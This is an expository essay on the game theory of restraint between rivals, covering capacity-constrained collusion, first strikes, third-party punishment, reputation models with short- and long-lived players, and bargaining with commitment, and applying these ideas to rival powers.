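Suppose that buyers want 100 units and will pay up to 1 for each, and that production costs nothing. Two firms that can each make 60 units split the market equally and sell 50 each. A firm that cheats by charging slightly less sells 60 and gains 10. In the price war that follows, it can still sell, at the full price, the 40 units its rival cannot supply, so it loses 10 a round. Now suppose the firms can make 90 and 30 units and divide sales in the same proportion. The larger firm sells 75, or 90 if it cheats, a gain of 15. In a price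 war its rival can supply only 30 units, so the larger firm can still sell 70 and loses only 5 a round.

| Capacities | Larger firm's gain from cheating | Its loss per round afterwards | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 80 and 40 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| 90 and 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 100 and 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |

In each row the threshold equals the larger firm's share of total capacity. Compte and colleagues prove this for any number of firms when the smaller ones together cannot serve the whole market. They consider strategies that keep market shares constant, but also show that large inequalities still make collusion harder under more general strategies when capacity is limited. In these conditions the main problem is deterring the largest firm. According to Garrod and Olczak, theorists broadly agree that asymmetries hinder collusion. In Garrod and Olczak's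 own model, where firms are poorly informed, collusion is also harder when the largest firm has more capacity or the smallest has less.

The weaker side does not need to match the stronger one, however. In a market of 100 units, firms with capacities of 100 and 1,000 have the same threshold as two firms with capacities of 100, which is one half. The larger firm can still sell only 100 units, and the smaller one can drive its profit to zero. A weaker power may likewise deter a much stronger one if it can inflict a large enough loss. When the firms are only just patient enough, they can sustain only a division of sales in proportion to capacity, not counting capacity beyond the size of the market. Firms with capacities of 100 and 1,000 would then have to share sales equally, while firms with 90 and 30 would have to split them three to one.

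Unequal strength can even make two rivals harder to restrain than three. In 1992, Nestlé bid for Perrier, whose capacity Compte and colleagues estimate at more than 13.7 billion litres a year, in a French bottled water market of about 5.25 billion. Nestlé and BSN, the third large producer, had 1.8 billion each. Their formula ignores capacity beyond the size of the market, so it gives a threshold of 5.25/8.85, or 0.59, before the merger. If Nestlé had simply taken over Perrier, leaving BSN as its only large rival, the threshold would have risen to 5.25/7.05, or 0.74.

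Nestlé planned to pass one of Perrier's main sources, Volvic, to BSN, which would have left two firms of similar size. The European Commission would not allow the merger with or without that transfer. It approved the deal, including the Volvic transfer, after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and 3 billion litres of capacity to a third company. Compte and colleagues complain that the Commission spent little time on how the division of capacity would affect collusion. Regulators may welcome a lopsided pair, because buyers benefit when the firms compete, but it is bad for anyone who wants two powers to hold back from fighting.

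### When the only enforcer can be removed

Unlike a firm in a price war, a power that loses a war may not survive to retaliate. Suppose two powers each get 2 a round while both show restraint. Either can strike first and get 3 in that round. If the strike succeeds, the attacker is alone and gets both shares, 4 a round, from then on. If it fails, the two stay hostile forever and each gets 0 a round.

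With δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 2/0.1 = 20, and sole dominance from the next round on is worth 0.9 × 4/0.1 = 36. A strike that succeeds with probability p is worth 3 + 36p. Restraint therefore holds only if 3 + 36p ≤ 20, which means p can be at most 17/36, or about 0.47. A larger prize lowers this limit.

| Value of sole dominance per round | Restraint fails above this chance of success (δ = 0.9) | The same with δ = 0.99 |
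|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Patience encourages restraint much less here than in the firms' markets, because a patient power cares more about both the future it would lose if its strike failed and the future it would win if it succeeded. When dominance is worth 4 and restraint 2, no amount of patience makes a power hold back if its strike has a better than even chance of succeeding.

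Fear of attack makes this worse. Suppose a power thinks there is a 5 per cent chance in each round that its rival will strike, leaving it with nothing whether or not the attack succeeds. Continued restraint is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 13.8 instead of 20, and the power is willing to strike first if its own chance of success is above 0.30. The rival can reason in the same way, so each side's suspicion gives the other a reason to attack.

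The direct remedy is to make it unlikely that either power can remove the other. A power can lower its rival's chance of success on its own by dispersing or hiding what it needs for retaliation. If this protection doesn't threaten the rival, it also reduces the rival's fear. A measure that protects a power but also improves its first strike helps less.

The danger of removal also changes how much a reputation is worth to its owner. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Luo (2025) models one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. The short-lived players care only about the current round, see everything the long-lived player has done, and suspect that it may be a commitment type, which always follows a fixed course of action. In each round, everyone's actions together determine the chance that the game ends, after which the long-lived player gets nothing. The player who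 may disappear is therefore the one building the reputation, rather than the one who would punish that player.

In the classic results, where exit is not possible, a sufficiently patient player can imitate the commitment type until others believe it, and so earn about as much as if everyone knew it was committed. Luo shows that when exit is possible, a reputation can be useless even to a very patient player, because the game may end before the others have learned anything. The patient player's payoff can be close to zero even where equilibria with a very high payoff exist.

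The result holds again if two conditions are both met. The committed course of action must be worth following given the chance of surviving to enjoy its rewards, and the short-lived players must act the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the long-lived one. In Luo's example, a chain store can fight each new competitor or accommodate it. If accommodation is nearly always fatal to the store, both conditions can hold, and then the store always fights and nobody enters. Without the condition on beliefs, there is also an equilibrium in which the store earns almost nothing. It accommodates at once because competitors would later reward it for revealing that it was flexible, although it will probably not survive to collect the reward.

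Luo's opponents are short-lived, whereas a rival superpower would plan ahead and might fear its own removal, so the mechanism is easier to apply here than the theorem. For example, if a power has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing in each round whatever it does, a discount factor of 0.9 is effectively 0.81, and a permanent loss of 1 a round has a present value of 4.3 instead of 9.

### What a third power can do

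Suppose that a third power survives the strike in the example and opposes the victor, so that the victor gets only 1 a round instead of 4. A strike is then worth at most 3 + 9 = 12, even if it is certain to succeed, while restraint is worth 20, so restraint holds at any probability of success. The third power only has to keep the value of victory below 17/9, or about 1.9 a round, which is a little less than each rival gets from peace.

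The third power might not oppose the victor, because doing so requires a sacrifice and the victim can no longer reward it. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak (2001) use evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population, to examine why anyone should punish a wrong done to someone else. They call a rule of behaviour a social norm if it obliges third parties to impose sanctions. Their main theorem is that punishment by the victim alone cannot stabilise behaviour in any repeated game of real strategic interest, while strategies that include third-party punishment can.

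The trouble with victim-only punishment is easiest to see with tit for tat. In a population that plays it, people who cooperate unconditionally do just as well, because nobody is defecting. Nothing stops them from becoming common, and once they are, defectors can live off them. A norm under which bystanders also punish those who fail to do their part closes this gap. (Such norms need not be good ones. Bendor and Swistak show that some stable norms leave everyone worse off, although better norms tend to be more robust.)

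Three powers are little like a population in which strategies spread. A third power is also almost always affected by the quarrel between the other two, which gives it its own motive to punish. If it lets the victor absorb the loser, it will face that victor alone, and in the example nothing will then restrain the victor if a second strike would succeed with probability above 0.47. As the only bystander, the third power cannot leave the punishing to others, although it may prefer to buy the victor off.

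In 1989, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen studied ostracism, in which a group expels a cheat. They found that it can support cooperation even though expelling someone also hurts the remaining members, and even when everyone knows which round will be the last. In a group of three, expulsion leaves two members with only each other's retaliation to fear, so the threat is most useful if nobody ever has to carry it out.

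Adding a third rival made restraint much rarer in laboratory experiments, but a price-cutting firm in those experiments could usually serve every buyer. Capacity limits can reverse the result. In a market for 100 units, three firms with capacities of 40 each sell 33.3 when all show restraint. A firm that cheats gains only 6.7 units, then loses 13.3 a round because its two rivals can supply all but 20. Restraint therefore holds if firms value each round at least one third as much as the one before it, compared with one half for two firms with capacities of 60 each. So a third power of similar strength can help when no single power can take everything at once, and hurt when one can.

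### Two against one

A third power can also join an attack. In the 1950s, the sociologist Theodore Caplow worked out which coalitions to expect in a group of three if each member wants to control as many of the others as it can. Suppose their strengths are 4, 3 and 2, so that any two outweigh the third. The middle power gains little by joining the strongest, because it would still be the junior partner and can already control the weakest by itself. It would rather join the weakest against the strongest. The strongest can prevent this only by winning over the weakest first. Caplow therefore expects the weakest to belong to every coalition, with one of the two stronger powers as the victim. If the strengths were 6, 3 and 2 instead, the strongest would outweigh the other two combined, and they could not restrain it.

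How strongly two powers are tempted to combine against a third depends on what they expect afterwards. Suppose three powers each get 2 a round, and two of them can attack the third with an 80 per cent chance of success. If they succeed, they divide its share and each gets 3 a round from then on, but if they fail, they get nothing. Restraint is worth 20 to each. The attack is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 = 23.6, counting the 2 that each still gets in the round of the attack, so they attack.

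That calculation assumes that the two survivors will leave each other alone. Suppose they instead expect to fight a war that each is equally likely to win and that destroys half of what there is to win. Each can then expect 15 after a successful attack instead of 30, which makes the attack worth only 12.8, so they hold back. The attack is worthwhile only if each expects more than 2.5 a round afterwards. Two powers can therefore remove a third more safely when they are better at restraining each other.

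The intended victim can also offer one of its attackers a better deal. If two powers agree to split the total of 6 equally, the third can offer one of them 4 and keep 2 for itself instead of getting nothing. The power now left out can then make its own offer, and the bidding can continue indefinitely, because the excluded power can always propose a division that is better for itself and for one of the others. In a triad such as the United States, the Soviet Union and China, alliances may therefore shift, and each power has some reason not to make a permanent enemy of either of the others.

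## Do two patient rivals gain reputations for restraint or for toughness?

Retaliation can restrain two powers that know exactly what the other wants, but real powers are less sure. A government may wonder whether its rival weighs gains and losses or would fight regardless, and that doubt gives the rival a reason to act as if it would. Game theorists model this doubt with commitment types, which in Luo's model are players who never change strategy. A normal player, who weighs gains and losses, can imitate a commitment type. Its reputation is then the others' belief that it may be one.

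Without such doubt, past good conduct is no evidence of future conduct. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that a repeated game is the same after any history as at the start. The standard theory therefore gives customers no more reason to expect good work from a firm after a hundred good deliveries than before the first. If there is even a small chance that the firm always works well, each good delivery becomes evidence that it does.

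### How a crowd can reward aggression

Suppose a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, and if it does, the store either shares the market or starts a price war. A town is worth 3 to the store if nobody enters, 1 if it shares and 0 if it fights. The competitor gets 0 by staying out, 1 by sharing and −1 in a price war. The game theorist Reinhard Selten noticed that a rational store should never fight. In the last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market there. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

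Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, let competitors suspect that the store might be one that always fights. Suppose they put the chance at 1 per cent. With one town left, a competitor stays out only if it puts this chance above one half. With two towns left, a normal store will sometimes fight, just often enough that a fight raises the next competitor's suspicion to one half. A fight is then twice as likely as the suspicion alone implies, so a suspicion above one quarter keeps the competitor out. The threshold halves with each further town, and with seven left it is 1 in 128. The first 14 of the 20 competitors therefore stay away.

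Here having many counterparts helps the aggressor. If rivals see a 1 per cent chance that a store is tough, a store with 20 branches keeps them out of most of its towns, while a store with one branch would deter none of them.

Imitation can support cooperation too. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) assumes a small chance that a player can only play tit for tat. A normal player then has a reason to cooperate in the early rounds to pass for a tit-for-tat player, even though both players know which round will be the last. This may partly explain why people in experiments cooperate when models without this uncertainty predict that they won't.

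### Why a short-sighted audience is easy to convince

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that a patient enough player facing short-lived opponents earns at least about as much in every equilibrium as if it could publicly commit to the action of its choice. The result requires some chance, however small, that the player really is committed to that action. The guarantee can fail in Luo's model, where a player may disappear.

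Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a firm that meets a new customer in each round. The firm's payoff comes first.

| | Customer orders a custom product | Customer orders a standard product |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works hard | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm shirks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the firm shirks, the customer orders the standard product, and each gets a payoff of 1. A customer orders the custom product only if she thinks the chance of hard work is at least one half. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the firm always works hard. Whenever a customer orders the standard product, she thinks hard work is no more likely than shirking. If the firm works hard anyway, the next customer's belief that it always does so at least doubles. After this happens nine times, the belief is above one half, and every later customer orders the custom product.

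By always working hard, the firm therefore gets at worst 0 for nine rounds and 2 in every round after that. With later rounds discounted, this averages 1.83 a round at δ = 0.99 and 1.98 at δ = 0.999. At δ = 0.9 it averages only 0.77, less than the firm gets by shirking, so the guarantee is useless to an impatient firm.

A patient player with a short-sighted audience gains whichever reputation suits it best, as the firm does for not exploiting its customers and the chain store does for fighting. But the audience has to see the player's conduct. Mailath and Samuelson describe a version in which customers can refuse to buy. Customers who buy nothing never learn how hard the firm would have worked, so an honest firm that everyone avoids may have no way to show that it is honest.

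### Why a patient rival is hard to convince

A customer who expects hard work can order the custom product without worrying about what the firm will do in later years. A patient rival has to consider how the other side will respond to its choice, so it may not choose its best immediate response even when it knows exactly what the other side will do next.

Mailath and Samuelson show this with an example adapted from Schmidt's work. The power chooses a row, the rival chooses a column, and the power's payoff is listed first.

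| | Rival plays L | Rival plays C | Rival plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plays T | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −6, 9 |
| Power plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The power and its rival would both do best if the power played T and the rival played L in every round. The rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the power is normal, a 10 per cent chance that it always plays T, and a 10 per cent chance that it is an enforcer. An enforcer plays T as long as the rival alternates between L and R, but plays B for ever once the rival breaks the pattern.

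There is an equilibrium in which the rival follows this pattern and the power always plays T. The power's payoff alternates between 10 and −6, averaging about 2, and the rival's alternates between 10 and 9, averaging about 9.5. The rival is certain that the power will play T in the next round, and L would give it 10 instead of 9. But if the rival always played L, it would have a 90 per cent chance of getting 10 a round and a 10 per cent chance of getting at most 1 a round. Its expected payoff would be at most 9.1 a round, so it keeps to the pattern. The power can't do better by playing B, because that would reveal that it is normal, and both would then settle on B and C, which gives the power 1.

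The power gains little from its perfect record of playing T. An enforcer would have the same record, so the rival never learns that it has nothing to fear. With these payoffs, a rival with a discount factor below about 0.65 would take the extra point, and the power would be better off.

### Reputations that a patient rival accepts

In 1993 Klaus Schmidt showed that the guarantee returns under two conditions. The power must be far more patient than its rival, and the action for which it wants to be known must hold the rival to its minmax payoff. No punishment can leave the rival with less than that, so fear of punishment no longer stops it from playing its best response. Schmidt calls games that meet the second condition games of conflicting interests. The chain-store game is one, because a competitor's best response to a store that always fights is to stay out and get 0, which is its minmax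 payoff.

In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, this condition favours harshness. The power can be generous, which gives it 3 and the rival 2 if the rival responds well, or harsh, which gives it 2 and the rival 0. Only the harsh action holds the rival to its minmax payoff. Schmidt's result therefore guarantees a patient power nearly 2 if the rival thinks the power may be committed to the harsh action. The result guarantees nothing if the possible commitment is to the generous action, although the power would prefer that commitment.

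Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), in *Reputation in Perturbed Repeated Games*, found a weaker guarantee for games in general. The guarantee holds because a rival won't indefinitely keep responding in ways that give it less than its minmax payoff. Suppose the power and its rival want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets 3 at its own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. The rival's minmax payoff is 0.75, so if the power always goes to its own favourite, the rival must eventually turn up there at least three quarters of the time. The power is therefore guaranteed about 2.25, compared with nearly 3 against short-lived opponents.

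### When both sides are equally patient

These results all assume that the power is much more patient than its rival, which is a poor description of two superpowers. Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, proved a kind of folk theorem for equally patient players. In most games, even with a small doubt about one player's type, that player may end up with any feasible payoff above its minmax.

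There are two exceptions. Both require that when the rival gives its best response to the power's committed action, the power gets the highest payoff that still leaves the rival with at least its minmax payoff. In the first, the committed action is also the power's best choice whatever the rival does. In the second, the rival's best response gives the rival exactly its minmax payoff, and such games have strictly conflicting interests. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, proved that a reputation does form in these games, and they contrast two small games to explain why.

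In one common-interest game, each player gets 1 if the power plays U and the rival plays L, and both get 0 otherwise. Cripps and Thomas showed in 1997 that both players can end up with almost nothing, even though a reputation for playing U would help both and so ought to be easy to gain. Pei (2023), in *Multiple Long-Run Players*, explains how. The rival plays R for a long time, while a normal power plays U in nearly every round but occasionally lapses into D. If it lapses while the rival is playing R, the two go on to an outcome worth as much to them as waiting out the remaining rounds. If it lapses while the rival is playing L, both get 0 forever, so the rival doesn't risk L for one good round. A normal power also lapses so rarely that playing U does little to distinguish a committed power from a normal one.

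Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the power is committed to U. At δ = 0.99, the two can go 138 rounds without any payoff before they cooperate, so the relationship is worth 0.25 a round on average instead of 1. At δ = 0.999, they can go 1,386 rounds without any payoff, and the average is still 0.25.

The other game is a chain-store game in which a single patient competitor decides every round whether to enter. The payoffs are the same as before, except that the store gets 2 instead of 3 when the competitor stays out. A normal store will share, and so reveal itself, only if it expects to get almost as much afterwards as it would by completing its reputation, which is nearly 2 a round. But when the store gets nearly 2, the competitor gets nearly 0. The competitor therefore can't expect much later reward for entering, and it has no reason to fear punishment for staying out, because nobody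 can force its payoff below 0.

The competitor enters only if there is a good chance that the store will share at once. In the last round before the competitor gives up, sharing is worth at most 2 to it, 1 immediately and at most 1 in all later rounds together. In a price war it loses 1. The chance of sharing must therefore be at least one third, so if the store fights, the competitor's estimate of the probability that the store is committed rises to at least 1.5 times what it was.

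| Discount factor | Chance of a lapse that keeps the rival playing R (common-interest game) | Chance of sharing that keeps the competitor entering (chain-store game) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 33% |

The table gives the lowest sufficient chance in the last round of resistance. In the common-interest game, this chance shrinks as the players become more patient, so the rival learns more slowly. In the chain-store game it stays the same, and a similar argument for earlier rounds limits how long the competitor can hold out. Those rounds barely affect the payoff of a very patient store, which earns close to 2.

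The theorem also requires the competitor to think other unusual types unlikely. A competitor that strongly expected the store to be a type that generously rewards resistance might resist for a long time.

### Does a world of two powers favour toughness?

Among equally patient players, then, a guaranteed reputation is often one that leaves the rival with as little as possible. The same is true in Chicken. Suppose each driver gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The best response to someone who never swerves is to swerve, which gives the stubborn driver 3, the highest payoff in the game, and leaves the other with 1, its minmax payoff. So a very patient driver will earn nearly 3 a round if the other slightly suspects it of never swerving, even if the other is just as patient.

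This doesn't show that two powers will usually be tough, because cooperation can be possible without being guaranteed. The prisoner's dilemma fits neither of Chan's exceptions, so everything from almost constant defection to full cooperation remains possible between patient players. A power also gains nothing in that game from a reputation for always defecting, because its rival's best response is to defect too, and the power could have had that outcome without the reputation. Toughness helps only when the rival's best response is to give way. That could be true in a crisis over territory, but not in an arms race that each side would rather continue than lose.

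The bad outcome in the common-interest game is also fragile. It relies on a punishment that gives both players a payoff of 0 for ever, and Pei notes that the bad outcome disappears if the players can renegotiate.

The order of moves matters too. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, study equally patient players who move in turn, each seeing the other's choice before responding. Suppose the rival in the common-interest game plays L. To punish it, the power would have to play D, losing a payoff of 1 and its reputation. It won't, so the rival can safely play L, and both earn close to 1. The result covers games in which the power's best outcome leaves the rival with more than its minmax payoff, as well as games with strictly conflicting interests. Powers that can see and answer each other's moves are therefore more likely to gain reputations that benefit both. The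 result still excludes the prisoner's dilemma, because the power's best outcome there leaves the rival with exactly its minmax payoff and does not result from one fixed action.

Evans and Thomas proved in 1997 that more elaborate commitments can give a patient power a much stronger guarantee. Their commitment type demands a particular response and punishes each refusal for longer than the one before. If the rival is patient and the power is far more patient, the power can secure nearly the highest payoff that still gives the rival its minmax payoff. This is hardly a reputation for restraint, since in Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, the power could earn nearly 2.67 by defecting in two rounds out of three while the rival always cooperated and got almost nothing. Mailath and Samuelson doubt that anyone would seriously suspect a rival of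 following such a complicated plan.

All of these guarantees, except one of Atakan and Ekmekci's, assume doubt about only one side. The 2005 theorem depends on this assumption. Two drivers can't both earn nearly 3 from a reputation for never swerving, and if each suspects the other, both may hold out until one gives in. The theorem that best supports the case for toughness therefore doesn't cover two powers that are equally uncertain about each other.

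### Why reputations fade

So far the players have seen each other's actions perfectly, but powers often see only signs of what their rivals have done. Mailath and Samuelson describe a result from 1996 in which imperfect observation helps the player building a reputation. The power will sometimes wrongly think that the rival has broken a pattern. An enforcer would then punish the rival and a normal power need not, so the rival gradually learns which one it faces. As a result, the hidden threat in the example with L, C and R no longer works.

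Reputations fade in the long run when players can't observe each other's actions clearly. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) shows that a normal player can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be part of an equilibrium if everyone knew its type. The others eventually learn that it is normal.

Suppose the firm's customers see only a review, which is good 90 per cent of the time if the firm works hard and 30 per cent of the time if it shirks. They are 99 per cent sure that the firm is committed to hard work, and they think a normal firm would work hard half the time. A bad review lowers their confidence only to 96 per cent, so the next customer still orders the custom product. The firm can therefore shirk once and gain 1 while losing almost nothing.

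The same is true in the next round, so a normal firm keeps shirking now and then. If it shirks half the time, only 60 per cent of its reviews are good, and after about 15 rounds customers will typically think it as likely to be normal as committed. When customers see the work itself, a single lapse exposes the firm, so a firm that never lapses can keep its reputation for ever.

The result largely carries over to two long-lived players, but its effect depends on the reputation. A power known for cooperating whatever its rival does will eventually lose that reputation, because a normal power would take advantage of it. Cooperation that depends on the rival's conduct can last, since retaliation may already make it worthwhile. A reputation for never swerving in Chicken can also last, because driving straight is the best response to a rival that swerves.

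Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew doubt about a player's type, for instance by letting the type change over time. Among states, a change of leadership could renew that doubt. Rivals would no longer be sure what kind of player they faced, so the new government would again have something to gain by imitating a commitment type, whether restrained or aggressive.

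## What happens when two sides must divide a gain and neither can go elsewhere?

A tough reputation between equally patient rivals is guaranteed only when just one of them is uncertain about the other. Two powers are usually uncertain about each other. Bargaining theory has studied that case in bilateral monopoly, where two sides, such as one seller and one buyer, can obtain a gain only from each other.

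### Why the division is open

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the only person who wants it and $10,000 to its owner. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so they have $10,000 to divide. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why nothing in the situation settles the price. If they agree on $15,000, the buyer would have paid $16,000 rather than lose the house, the owner would have taken $14,000 rather than keep it, and each knows this about the other. The same is true of nearly every other price. Each side asks for what it guesses the other will accept.

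*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) showed that impatience can determine how a gain is split. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a gain of 1. A player who refuses an offer makes the next proposal, but each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by δ, which is less than 1.

The proposer keeps a share x of the gain. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore offers exactly δx and keeps 1 − δx. This equals x, so x = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 the first proposer gets 0.53 and the other side gets 0.47, and they agree in the first round. As δ approaches 1, both shares approach one half.

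If the players differ in patience, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ the other's. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the more patient player gets 0.69 if it proposes first and 0.66 if it doesn't. Rubinstein also considers players who pay a fixed cost for each round of delay. The first proposer then gets everything if its cost is even slightly lower than the other's, but only an amount equal to the other's cost if its own is higher.

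These results require each side to know exactly how patient the other is, and in the fixed-cost version a tiny difference can have a large effect. Two governments in a dispute seldom have such exact knowledge.

### What an alternative partner is worth

An outside option is what a party gets if it leaves the relationship. Suppose the second player in Rubinstein's game, with δ at 0.9, can refuse an offer and take a deal elsewhere. A deal worth 0.3 changes nothing, because the player gets 0.47 by staying, so nobody would believe a threat to leave. If the deal is worth 0.6, the first player has to match it and keeps 0.4.

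If a merchant can choose among many agents, he can reject one agent's harsh demand and hire another, even if the first has committed himself to that demand. When two powers can get something only from each other, each gets nothing by leaving, so it may accept any demand that leaves it part of the gain.

### Binding oneself to a demand

Schelling's answer to the open division is tactical. A bargainer can gain by giving up some of its own freedom to concede, provided that the other side sees it do so. His buyer, who values the house at $20,000, makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so the owner can take $16,000 or keep the house. (The owner might still pay the third party to cancel the bet, so the tactic works best if that person is hard to reach.)

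Governments can do something similar. Schelling notes that a government has a firmer position when it is bound by a law, and the legislature won't meet in time to change it, than when it is free to make the best deal it can. Before talks, national representatives also make public statements that rouse opinion at home against any concession.

The tactic fails when both sides use it. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its author when signed but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. If the letters cross, both are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. A constructed example shows why both may go ahead despite this risk.

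Suppose two players will split a gain of 1 equally if neither is committed to a demand. Each can try to commit to a demand of 0.8, and an attempt succeeds half the time. If only one attempt succeeds, that player gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If both succeed, neither gets anything. The table gives a player's expected share.

| | Other stays flexible | Other tries to bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| You stay flexible | 0.50 | 0.35 |
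| You try to bind yourself | 0.65 | 0.375 |

Each player does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try, and a quarter of the time they end in stalemate. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It disappears if commitments hold more than 60 per cent of the time, because trying to commit against an opponent who is also trying then becomes too dangerous. Very reliable commitments make players more careful, but they don't determine which of the two should give way.

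Vincent Crawford reached a related conclusion in 1982 with a model in which each player alone knows how much it would lose by backing down from its demand. Dutta (2011) writes in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that disagreement can occur in this model, and that if a large loss is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of it. This is because a commitment that probably won't hold does little to discourage the other side from making its own.

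A bargainer can also stake its reputation on a demand. Schelling notes that a union that negotiates with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it with the others, while an employer with one plant and one union can't make that argument. Two powers that deal mostly with each other are more like the employer, although each can still say that a concession would weaken it with its public at home and in its next dispute with the same rival.

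### Waiting for the other side to give in

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), neither player knows whether the other is a commitment type, which always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less, or a flexible player imitating one. When their demands add up to more than the whole, each waits for the other to give in.

Compromise doesn't help in this model. If the players can make offers often, a player that reveals it is flexible while the other might still be inflexible has to give in almost immediately, so each player's only remaining choice is when to concede.

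Suppose both demand a share a, which is more than one half, and discount the future at a rate r per period. (A rate of 0.05 corresponds to a δ of about 0.95.) If you concede now, you get 1 − a. Waiting a short time costs you r(1 − a) per unit of time, because you receive your 1 − a later. Waiting also gives the other side a chance to concede, in which case you get a instead of 1 − a, a gain of 2a − 1. If the other side concedes at rate λ, you are indifferent between waiting and conceding when λ(2a − 1) = r(1 − a), so

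λ = r(1 − a)/(2a − 1).

Each side has to concede at exactly this rate, because you would certainly wait if your opponent conceded faster and give in at once if it conceded more slowly.

If a = 0.6, r = 0.05 and each side has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, the concession rate is 0.05 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.1 per period. Only flexible players give in, so the longer neither side concedes, the more convinced each becomes that the other is stubborn. The estimated probability of stubbornness rises from 10 per cent to 27 per cent after 10 periods and 74 per cent after 20. It reaches 100 per cent after ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 periods, by which time every flexible player has conceded.

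Both sides must become certain of the other's stubbornness at the same time. If you became sure in period 15 that your opponent was stubborn while it still had doubts about you, you would give in then if you were flexible. Your opponent would expect this and stop conceding shortly before, so you would no longer have a reason to wait.

Each flexible player expects 0.4 of the gain in this standoff, since it is willing to concede at the start. That is a fifth less than the half it would get from an immediate equal split. When both players are flexible, they lose about 17 per cent of the gain to delay. In one case in a hundred both are stubborn, and they never agree.

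Larger demands make matters worse for both.

| Share each side demands | Concession rate | Longest standoff between flexible players (periods) | What a flexible player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.225 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 23 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.038 | 61 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.017 | 138 | 0.20 |

Making stubbornness less likely doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the chance were one in a thousand, the standoff over 0.6 could last 69 periods, and a flexible player would still expect 0.4.

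A choice of demands helps. Suppose you demand 0.6 and your rival demands 0.8, with the other numbers unchanged. Conceding would give your rival 0.4 but you only 0.2, so your rival has more to lose by waiting. To keep it waiting, you have to concede at rate 0.05, while it concedes at only 0.025. You would then need 46 periods to convince your rival that you were stubborn, and it would need 92 to convince you. Both sides have to become certain at the same time, so the rival makes up the difference by giving in at the outset with a probability of 68 per cent. If the chance of stubbornness is one in a thousand, this rises to 97 per cent. The side with the more modest demand therefore wins more often as true stubbornness becomes rarer.

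Abreu and Gul prove that if each side can imitate many types of stubborn bargainer, delay disappears as the chance that either is really stubborn approaches zero. The shares are then inversely proportional to the discount rates. Two equally patient players split the gain evenly, while a player with half the other's discount rate gets two thirds. Rubinstein's players reach the same division when rounds are short, but in Abreu and Gul's model the order of proposals doesn't matter as long as both sides can make frequent offers.

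This is encouraging for two powers of similar patience, provided that real stubbornness is rare and each might believably hold out for a moderate share. Kokotajlo worries that agents will rush to make themselves truly unable to concede. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of being stubborn, both are stubborn a quarter of the time, and then they never agree, however long they wait.

### Contracts that settle the future

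Powers usually keep interacting while they bargain, with tariffs in place or ships on patrol until they reach a deal. In a 2007 model by Dilip Abreu and David Pearce, two equally patient players repeat the same game, and at any time either can accept the other's offer of a binding contract that divides all later gains.

Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, calls their result striking. As the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, every equilibrium approaches the division John Nash proposed in the 1950s. Under Nash's proposal, each side chooses how to behave for as long as there is no deal, and the deal then divides what both gain compared with having no deal. In Wolitzky's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Both players defect until they agree on a contract, which gives each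 of them 1.

Abreu and Pearce predict a single outcome where the folk theorem allows many, but they assume that stubborn players announce their type at the start. Wolitzky drops this assumption and adds a "soft" type, which at first behaves exactly like the tough type but may concede at a random time.

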